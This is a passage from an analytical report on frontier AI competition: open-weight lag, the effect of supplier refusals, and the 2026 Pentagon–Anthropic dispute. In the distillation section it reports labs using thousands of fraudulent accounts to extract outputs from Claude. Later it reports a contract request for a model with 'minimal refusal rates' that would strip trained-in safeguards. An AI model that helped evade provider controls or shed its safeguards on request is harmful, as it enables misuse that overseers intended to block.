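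Ideas also spread when staff change jobs, and researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as the French lab Mistral. But researchers also move to labs that pay more, and Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Published research helps richer labs as well as poorer ones, since the richest labs read everyone else's papers. Epoch AI doubts that either staff moves or published research makes up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. A gap of that size is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) put together.

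### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A lab sends the stronger model a huge number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The lab needs only an account, not access to the stronger model's parameters.

American labs complained about this in February 2026. According to Just Security, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that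 the agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Their advisory lists the models each company targeted and describes how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

Sources disagree about how much Chinese labs gained from distilling American models. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as writing that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China likewise found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), one US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people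 familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique.

Epoch AI tried to measure the gain from distillation using smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time. On a competition mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, while distilled models with 32 billion, 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 72.6, 55.5 and 28.9 per cent respectively. Distillation therefore works well, but only if the distilled model is large enough. Distilling R1 also takes surprisingly little data, about 4 billion tokens, so the quantities in the September advisory are large enough to matter.

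Using a broader set of tests, Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computation a lab needs by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten. If the factor were four, a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power would perform as though it had two-fifths. Epoch's estimate seems the most plausible reading of patchy evidence, and it lies between the rival accounts. Distillation would explain much of how labs with less computing power keep up, but they would still need their own engineers, chips and training by trial and error.

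Leading labs can also restrict distillation. *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as detection improves. If a lab keeps its best model for its own use or for selected customers, rivals cannot distil it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

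Open-weight models are the most visible result of this catching up. Any company with the hardware can sell access to them, which increases the number of suppliers without requiring more training runs and limits what closed labs can charge for the same capabilities.

Analysts usually measure the gap between open and closed models by how long ago the best closed model performed as well as the best open one does now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap. It differs from how long the open model's developer will take to reach today's frontier, which nobody can measure yet.

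Epoch AI found that the backward-looking gap averaged four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three in the period to October 2025. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better, using an index that combines scores from many tests. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test scores and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. The average gap rises to six months under a stricter rule that requires the open model to have the higher score.

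Other evaluators have used different tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates a model's ability from which tasks it solves and how hard those tasks are. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a public index and found that the same model lagged by only 3.4 months. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the newest figures, from September and October.

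| Evaluator | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best on each day, January–May 2026 | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 |
| yaroslavvb | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| UK AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | Open-weight models as a group | About 7 |
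| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

The lower figures probably make open models look better than they are. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, and CAISI has results from both public and private ones. On a public test of software engineering, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, they scored 42 and 78. The private test may be harder, so tuning may not explain the whole difference. Closed labs also hold back some of their best models, so the measured frontier is lower than the real one.

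Nearly all measurements put the gap at four to eight months, and the newest are towards the upper end. Single results can make it seem to vanish. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat leading American models in one evaluator's tests of website coding, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" the American lead. The British and American institutes then tested it together, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found its cyber capabilities significantly below those of the most recent frontier models.

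Open models also depend on companies continuing to give them away. Meta, once the best-known advocate of open models, has moved towards closed releases, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same, though Baidu moved towards open releases after DeepSeek's success. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

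### How a leader could pull away

The lag between the leading labs and their followers has stayed within months partly because both have progressed at similar speeds. AI that speeds up AI research could end that, because the lab with the best model and the most chips can run the most automated researchers, which helps it build a better model sooner. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the gains from AI-assisted research were noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected them to become decisive within a few years.

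Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports on the code behind Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The share of working days on which contributors added very-high-effort code rose from about 2 per cent in spring 2025 to about 8 per cent a year later. This is good evidence that AI helps programmers, but weaker evidence of a growing lead, because rivals can buy coding tools too. A lab gains an advantage only from models it has not released or from having more chips to run them on.

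If a leader does accelerate, the lag in months will understate its lead. Suppose a follower starts four months behind and the leader then doubles its pace. A year later, the follower has reached the level the leader passed eight months earlier, but the leader is ahead by what would have been sixteen months of progress at the old pace.

Automated research could instead increase the number of frontier labs. Patel argued that few technologies spread as fast as improvements in AI methods, and Amodei accepted that if AI models can build other models, the ability to do so might spread throughout the economy. Cheap AI researchers would help everyone if good ideas are the main constraint, but if experiments need enormous computing power, they would help whoever owns it.

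The largest data-centre companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Labs with large sales can put more capital into their next model. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew from $1 billion to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, while CAISI puts Z.ai's revenue that year at $105 million.

But investors can keep a lab going long after it would have failed on sales alone. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and about $65 billion by July. State funds and subsidised computing power also help leading Chinese developers bear heavy losses. Google and Meta can pay for training out of their advertising revenue. In the Cournot model, every company must cover its costs, so the model may predict too few labs while such backing lasts.

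A lab needs chips as well as money. Epoch AI estimates that demand for running models is growing much faster than the capacity to run them, which favours labs that have already signed long contracts. American export controls make the shortage worse for Chinese labs, and Huawei produces far less computing power than Nvidia. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Chinese labs can still rent computing power abroad or buy smuggled chips, and Epoch AI thinks the overall gap in computing has not changed much so far. Distillation is another way around the controls, because it gives a lab some of the capabilities of models trained on American chips.

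### Telling the forces apart

Several of these forces would produce the same headline, such as a narrower lag or one fewer lab. More specific observations could separate them.

| Force | Observation that would show it winning |
|---|---|
| Published research | Followers reproduce a new method within months, even when they could not use the leader's model |
| Staff mobility | Labs founded by people who left the leaders reach the frontier within a year or two |
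| Distillation | The lag grows after leaders block suspicious accounts or withhold their best models |
| Open-weight releases | The price of an ability falls close to its running cost soon after an open model matches it |
| AI-accelerated research | The leader's margin in ability grows while its share of computing power stays the same |
| Capital | Labs with competitive models merge or give up because they cannot pay for the next one |
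| Scarce chips | Well-funded labs fall behind while they wait for chips, and recover when supply improves |

The distillation test may produce a result first, since American labs now have the evidence and the motive to restrict access. Only a large change would be detectable, because two evaluators' estimates for the same model can differ by more than two months.

Sutton's theory takes longer to test. If AI revenue grows tenfold and three to five labs still share the frontier, each with a much larger training budget, the theory will have passed the test. It would be weakened if new labs kept arriving that could match the leaders and cover their own costs. Labs that survive only on subsidies would show how patient their backers are, and could close when the funding ends.

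## What one company's refusal achieves when others can supply

Whether a refusal stops the buyer depends on how many other suppliers there are and how likely they are to refuse too. A simple probability model shows how quickly a second, third or tenth supplier weakens a refusal. Real refusals over military AI, police facial recognition, cloud storage and execution drugs show what the model leaves out.

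### The chance that every supplier refuses

Suppose n companies can supply what a buyer wants, and each refuses with probability r. The buyer goes without only if all n refuse. If the companies decide independently, the probability of that is rⁿ.

One company's refusal is decisive if it prevents the buyer from getting what it wants. That requires all n − 1 other companies to refuse, which has probability rⁿ⁻¹ if each refuses independently with probability r. A sole supplier's refusal is always decisive because the buyer has no alternative.

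| Chance that each company refuses (r) | Able suppliers (n) | Buyer goes without (rⁿ) | One refusal is decisive (rⁿ⁻¹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 90% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 73% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

If ten companies each refuse nine times in ten, on average one will still agree, and the buyer needs only one. At that rate of refusal, a single company's decision will more likely than not determine whether the buyer is supplied, as long as there are no more than seven suppliers. If each company refuses only half the time, that chance is already down to 50% with two suppliers.

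In these formulas, n is the number of companies that can do the particular job, so it might be two or three for breaking into foreign networks and dozens for transcribing phone calls. One lab's refusal could matter a great deal for the first job and not at all for the second.

### Why companies do not decide independently

Companies' decisions tend to be correlated when the same law covers them or when they hire from the same small group of engineers. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a new law or a strong norm among staff makes every company refuse, and that otherwise each refuses independently with a probability of one in six. Any given company still refuses half the time, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5. Ten such companies would all refuse about 40 per cent of the time, leaving the buyer with no supplier, compared with 0.1 per cent if each had an independent 50 per cent chance of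 refusing.

When one company refuses a contract, the money it gives up can attract another. Imagine a contract worth $200 million, which the buyer splits equally among the companies that accept it. Accepting costs each company $80 million in departing staff and lost customers. Two companies will accept, because each receives $100 million. A third would receive only $67 million, so it stays out. If one of the two then refuses on principle, a company that had stayed out will take its place, because it would now receive $100 million. The refusal changes which companies sell but not how many. The buyer would be left without a supplier only if accepting cost every company able to do the work more than $200 million.

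### What a refusal can achieve without stopping the buyer

A buyer that finds another supplier may still lose time negotiating a new contract and testing a new product. It may also pay more, since the remaining sellers know it has few alternatives. If the buyer is a ministry seeking a surveillance system, a six-month delay spares people six months of surveillance, and a high enough price could lead the ministry to watch fewer people.

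The buyer may also end up with a worse product. This reduces harm only if it leads the buyer to do less, and it can backfire. When Google left a Pentagon project in 2018, Chris Lynch, then head of the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, said the Pentagon would go ahead with less capable people. He warned that a weaker product might endanger soldiers and lead to mistakes, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley*. Lynch's job was to recruit engineers, so he had a reason to say this. But a system that misidentifies people in drone footage is also worse for the people in the footage.

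A public refusal reveals what the buyer asked for, which voters and legislators might not otherwise find out. It can also make other companies more willing to refuse next time. Suppose one of three suppliers refuses, and this raises the chance that each of the other two will refuse from 50 to 70 per cent. If those two decide independently, the chance that both refuse nearly doubles, from 25 to 49 per cent. This effect on other companies is the best argument for a refusal that fails to stop the buyer today, but also the hardest to check, since nobody can observe what those companies would have done otherwise.

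### How open-weight models limit the delay

Even if every lab refuses, the buyer can wait for an open-weight model that is good enough and run it on its own hardware. Suppose open-weight models reach a given ability L months after the leading closed model, and the labs refuse t months after the ability first appeared. The buyer then waits L − t months, plus setup time.

Most measurements put L, the time open models take to match a new ability, at four to eight months. If every lab refused on the day the ability appeared, the buyer would wait that long. If they refused three months later, the wait would be one to five months. For abilities that open models already have, the buyer would wait only for set-up. According to Schneier on Security, the Pentagon had put dozens of open-weight models into use by March 2026.

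In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, Nathan Lambert, who develops open models at the research institute AI2, estimated that running a model with two trillion parameters might need hardware costing $100,000 a day and the expertise to build a working system around it. That would rule out most users, but a defence ministry can afford the hardware, at about $37 million a year. A ministry might refuse to run a Chinese model, in which case the relevant lag is that of the best open model from a country it trusts.

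The limit on delay applies to uses with a fixed standard, such as transcribing calls. A buyer that needs to outdo a rival, as in cyberattacks, would stay several months behind for as long as the labs kept refusing. Lambert and the policy writer Ball expected the gap between open and closed models to widen, because the leading labs have more computing power, data and talent. If they are right, a united refusal would cause a longer delay than it does now.

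### Patel's argument for laws and norms

In March 2026, Dwarkesh Patel responded to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, arguing that refusals cannot prevent mass surveillance, whether there are few labs or many. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably decline to buy from a company that might cut it off, but could not reasonably try to destroy the company for refusing its terms.

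Patel's argument starts with American law, which gives people no constitutional protection for data they share with a bank, phone company or email provider. The government can obtain such data in bulk without a warrant. So far it has lacked the staff to do much with it, and AI removes that limit. Patel estimates that processing one frame every ten seconds from each of the country's 100 million security cameras would cost about $30 billion a year, at 1,000 tokens a frame and 10 cents per million tokens. He expects the price of a given AI ability to fall tenfold every year, which would reduce the cost to $300 million within two years. His estimate leaves out the cost of obtaining the footage, much of which belongs to private owners, but the processing would soon be cheap for a government.

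Patel accepts that having only three leading AI companies gives the state a clear and narrow target for its pressure, but he thinks the spread of the technology makes the state's task even easier. The best models of early 2027 might be able to support mass surveillance, and by 2028 open models would be able to do the same. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all refused to help, the government could run an open model that was behind the frontier but good enough to take notes on a camera feed. He also expects that within 12 months many others could train models as good as today's best, and that one of them would be willing to help.

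The formula supports him, but only because of open-weight models. If three labs each refuse with a probability of 0.9, the government has a 73 per cent chance of getting nothing. If threats reduce each lab's probability of refusing to 0.5, that chance falls to 12.5 per cent. If the labs hold firm but seven equally reluctant competitors appear, it falls only to 35 per cent, so pressure on a few labs reduces it more than the arrival of more closed ones does. A suitable open-weight model is equivalent to a supplier that never refuses (r = 0), so it reduces the chance to zero.

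Patel concludes that a free society has to use its political system to make laws and norms against government use of AI for surveillance and censorship. He compares these to the norm against using nuclear weapons that took hold after the Second World War. He praises Anthropic's refusal for helping to set such a norm, though he doesn't expect refusals to be enough.

He also opposes a powerful AI regulator. Officials could stretch a term such as "threats to national security" to cover a model that refuses to help with surveillance, or call a model manipulative because it criticises the government's tariffs. He would rather ban specific destructive uses and limit by law what the government may do with AI. He concedes that some wider regulation is probably inevitable and that it could help labs coordinate on safety, but says he doesn't know how to design it so a government couldn't abuse it.

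One of Patel's own examples shows how a law can fail. A statute allowed the National Security Agency to collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The agency used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and a secret court approved this for years. Officials could reinterpret a new ban on AI surveillance in the same way. Someone outside the government would have to notice, and a supplier that knows what its customer is asking for is well placed to notice. Refusals and laws may therefore work better together than Patel's argument suggests.

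### When the refusal is a mistake

Having many suppliers also protects customers from refusals that are arbitrary or wrong. A lab might refuse to help with a hospital's virus research because it resembles weapons work, or drop a customer whose politics its executives dislike. If each supplier wrongly refuses one customer in ten, and suppliers decide independently, then having three suppliers instead of one reduces the share of customers left without service from one in ten to one in a thousand.

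Ball makes a similar case for open-weight models, which he calls an insurance policy. He expects people to depend on AI to speak, work and challenge those in power, and governments to want control over it. He also told Lambert that people in other countries fear an American president could order American labs to turn off public services that run on their models. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from a country that already has a copy.

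Additional suppliers weaken justified and unjustified refusals equally. People who think labs mostly refuse for good reasons will therefore want fewer suppliers, while people who distrust lab executives will want more. Legislators can partly avoid this choice by banning a specific use for all suppliers and leaving the rest of the market open.

### Google and Project Maven, 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme to label objects in drone footage automatically, so that analysts could find targets faster. Google started working on it in late 2017. About 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest in April 2018 (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018). On 1 June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract but would keep working on it until March 2019 (The Intercept, 2018). The company had described the job as worth only $9 million, but leaks showed that executives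 thought it could bring in $250 million a year.

More than a dozen large defence companies offered to take over, the Center for Public Integrity found, and the Pentagon had nine months to arrange it. Accounts of who actually replaced Google differ, probably because several companies took parts of the work:

- ECS Federal had been the main support contractor since September 2017 and stayed on, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD*. It won three of the four contracts that Maven issued between September 2018 and February 2020, by the Pentagon inspector general's count in Tech Inquiry's *DNL DataFusion*.
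- Microsoft and Amazon won contracts for similar work on drone footage within about a year of Google's decision, worth a reported $30 million and $20 million, according to ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft won $50m in military contracts after Google's Project Maven exit*.
- Palantir had taken over Maven work by December 2019, according to a report covered in The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019).

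Google did not leave completely either. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which a Google executive said that an unnamed company would continue the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service.

None of these accounts mentions an interruption. Maven's systems now operate in every branch of the American military, according to the publisher's summary of *Project Maven* (W. W. Norton). The Pentagon later certified Palantir as the only possible supplier of Maven's targeting tool, Poulson reports in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*. The Pentagon, which had a dozen volunteers in 2018, had come to depend on one company for a central part of the system.

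The refusal had more effect on policy. An internal Pentagon memo of 28 June 2018 warned that the department had "stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative". The department then asked an advisory board of technology executives to draft ethical principles for military AI. The Google dispute also halted, at least temporarily, a discussion among officials about whether to tell weapons engineers more clearly that existing policy did not ban autonomy.

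The norm lasted less than seven years at Google. Days after the Maven decision, the company pledged not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the pledge in February 2025 and in 2026 agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, but management went ahead. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's position and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists employees used to organise. By then Google could point to several competitors that had accepted similar terms, so acceptance can spread between companies just as refusal can.

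### Police facial recognition, 2020

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies withdrew facial recognition from American police within four days. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress on 8 June that IBM no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its Rekognition system. Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law. The timing makes it unlikely that these decisions were independent. The same protests, and years of criticism from the same researchers and campaigners, had put pressure on all three companies.

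Police departments had little need to find new suppliers. Microsoft said it had not been selling them facial recognition, and Amazon had few publicly known police customers. Specialist companies such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI already supplied the police and continued to do so. Clearview's business depended on law enforcement, so its r was close to zero. The three refusals were highly correlated, but they came from companies with only a small share of the market.

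Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in May 2021, when Congress had still not passed the national rules that Amazon and Microsoft wanted. Boston's council had voted on 24 June 2020 to stop city agencies from using facial recognition from any supplier, as San Francisco had done in 2019. But laws can weaken too, as in Virginia, which banned most local police use in 2021 and allowed it again, with conditions, a year later.

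### Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The recordings took up as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre, according to a later Guardian report published in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's storage and AI services.

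Microsoft took 50 days to act, but Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first report. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, though neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. The military said it had backed up its data in advance and suffered no security damage, according to All Israel News' *IDF says it preempted Microsoft ban on Intelligence unit’s cloud access*. The military had an obvious reason to say this, but Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* also reported that the unit withdrew its data before the cut-off.

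Part of the delay came from another Microsoft rule, which bars the company from reading its customers' data, so it investigated using its own accounts, emails and internal documents. Smith thanked The Guardian for finding sources with information that Microsoft could not access. Employees had protested for months, but IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* credits outside journalism and the legal review with triggering the decision.

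Microsoft's two main competitors were unlikely to refuse next. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a cloud contract with Israel, Project Nimbus. According to an investigation quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the contract prevents them from suspending Israel's access even if an agency breaks their terms of service. Both companies deny evading any legal obligations. In effect, Israel had secured an r of zero from two large suppliers four years before Microsoft refused. When EFF, an American digital rights group, asked both companies how they were keeping their human rights promises, neither gave a substantive answer.

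By May 2026 Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, according to estimates in Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Microsoft kept mainly simple applications such as office software, and both sides expected to renew their contract on a smaller scale.

The refusal changed Microsoft more than it changed what the unit could do. Globes reports that the head of Microsoft Israel left after an internal investigation into its work with the ministry. In June 2026 Microsoft promised stronger checks before it signs national security contracts, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance* (2026). Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* also includes regular reviews of how customers' projects change and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. These steps could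 help Microsoft refuse earlier next time, before a customer has built anything it would need to move.

A refusal also shows buyers that a supplier can cut them off. The Israel Democracy Institute treated the episode as a national security vulnerability, saying that "the push of a button in Redmond" could disable Israeli intelligence work. Governments that share this worry have a reason to demand contracts like Nimbus, which would make later refusals less likely.

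### Lethal injection drugs, from 2011

Drug makers came much closer to a united refusal. Most American states with the death penalty had used the anaesthetic sodium thiopental in executions. Its only American manufacturer, Hospira, planned to move production to Italy, but the authorities there wanted a guarantee that none would be used in executions. Hospira could not give one, and in January 2011 it stopped making the drug. States switched to pentobarbital, but in July its Danish manufacturer, Lundbeck, restricted distribution to keep it from prisons that carried out executions. In December the European Union began requiring official permission to export either drug, so that authorities could stop shipments meant for executions. When Pfizer imposed controls similar to Lundbeck's in May 2016, states lost their last open-market source of federally approved execution drugs.

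This case differs from the others in two ways. European law covered several suppliers at once, so one company could not easily profit from another's refusal. Prisons also bought very little compared with hospitals, so a manufacturer that supplied executions risked its reputation, and possibly its European exports, for almost no revenue. A large military AI contract gives competitors a much stronger reason to accept work that another company refuses.

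The refusals had measurable effects. In Texas, the drugs for one execution cost less than $100 before the switch to pentobarbital and nearly $1,300 afterwards. South Carolina, which said it could not obtain the drugs, carried out no executions between May 2011 and September 2024. Across the country, executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016. The refusals cannot explain the whole fall, because juries were also imposing fewer death sentences and courts were halting some executions. But South Carolina resumed executions only after a 2023 law let it keep its suppliers secret and it found pentobarbital again, which suggests that the shortage was a large part of the reason for its pause.

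States found other suppliers from the start. Several imported thiopental from a London wholesaler. Federal agents seized Georgia's supply in March 2011. In 2013 Texas turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, and many states passed laws to hide their suppliers' names.

Some states substituted midazolam, a sedative that many doctors considered unsuitable for lethal injection, and prisoners suffered as a result. In April 2014 Clayton Lockett died in Oklahoma 43 minutes after his execution began. Three months later Joseph Wood took nearly two hours to die in Arizona.

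Other states changed how they execute prisoners. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in March 2025. Executions nationwide rose above 40 again that year.

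## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented case of an AI lab refusing a government that could buy from its competitors. The lawsuits that followed revealed emails and memos that would normally have stayed private. The fullest account is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side disputed.

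### The contract and its two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Of the four labs the Pentagon hired that year, only Anthropic had clearance for confidential military use before the dispute, according to DW. The Pentagon therefore had only one supplier ready for its most sensitive work, though it could bring in the other three.

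Anthropic already gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce either restriction by technical means. As Gantt suspected, it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

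Nobody at the Pentagon recorded these restrictions as a security risk while they were in force. The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand a general policy, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's contracts for AI services. Every lab that wanted the Pentagon's business then faced the same choice as Anthropic.

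### The February deadline and the blacklist

Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March. On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

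Those two threats rest on opposite views of the market, because a buyer needs to compel a supplier only when it has few good alternatives and can't easily do without that supplier.

Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. President Trump acted before the deadline arrived, with a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, and Hegseth followed a little over an hour later. Together with the formal paperwork, their posts created three separate bans:

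- Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, including agencies with no role in national security. The Pentagon and some others had six months to phase it out.
- Hegseth barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.
- The formal designation, dated 3 March, excluded Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems as a contractor or subcontractor. A few days later the department's chief information officer told officials to remove its products within 180 days.

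Hegseth's ban on contractors was potentially the most destructive of the three. Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power and also sell to the military, so they might have had to choose between the two customers. For that reason, a Lawfare podcast discussed the broadest reading of the order as "effectively a death sentence." The government later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth the power to impose the ban.

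### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It had been preparing for more military work for at least three weeks. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon signed a document on 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI had accepted an expanded version of its 2025 contract. When Hegseth told Amodei about other vendors, one of them, OpenAI, had apparently already agreed to do more.

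The Pentagon then widened its choice of suppliers. On 1 May it made agreements with seven companies, and on 31 August ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the portal that Claude was meant to join. The 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products would have passed at the start of September, so the timing of the August additions may not be a coincidence.

Changing systems takes longer than signing a contract. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, and the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it. Contractors had also built Claude into products they sold to the government. Trade associations told Lin's court that the bans had left their members' "workflows thrown into disarray" and that some would have to re-engineer their products. But the bans caused most of that disruption, since Anthropic had offered an orderly handover.

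The replacement was also incomplete. On 7 April Anthropic announced a programme to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. News reports cited in the district court's order said that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying the model, even though the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a security risk the month before.

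The government apparently thought it could replace Claude but didn't want to go without Mythos, which would have given Anthropic some leverage. Lin did not describe the agencies' terms for using Mythos, so it is unclear from this episode whether that leverage won Anthropic any limits on their use.

### What the replacement contracts allow

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. These limits sound similar to those the Pentagon had just refused to accept from Anthropic. But Hegseth's January order required "any lawful use" language in AI contracts, so OpenAI's limits probably add little to what the law already forbids.

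Amodei dismissed those limits in a memo to staff that later leaked. He called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had described "safety theater", and some of their public statements "straight up lies". He had seen the Pentagon's demands firsthand, but he was also writing about a competitor that had just taken Anthropic's customer.

Biddle obtained some of the contract records through a freedom of information lawsuit. One of them, a heavily redacted update to OpenAI's 2025 contract, includes a request for a version of the company's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it.

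The evidence is mixed on whether the document was a draft. Biddle had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents he received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI. The final wording remains in dispute, but the document at least shows what the Pentagon wanted.

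The clause concerns refusals that can be trained into the model itself, a different safeguard from the one Anthropic fought over. On classified systems, these refusals may be the only safeguard that still works after delivery. A contract that promised few refusals would remove most of that protection, even if it also prohibited surveillance.

Google's terms are clearer. Its 2026 deal for "any lawful purpose" uses almost exactly the language that Anthropic had rejected. So the Pentagon got the permission it wanted from at least one other leading lab, and at least something close to that permission from OpenAI.

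### What Anthropic lost and gained

The contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, or roughly 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Accounts differ on whether the Pentagon cancelled it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says that the department cancelled its contracts with the company, but government lawyers told Lin's court that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended.

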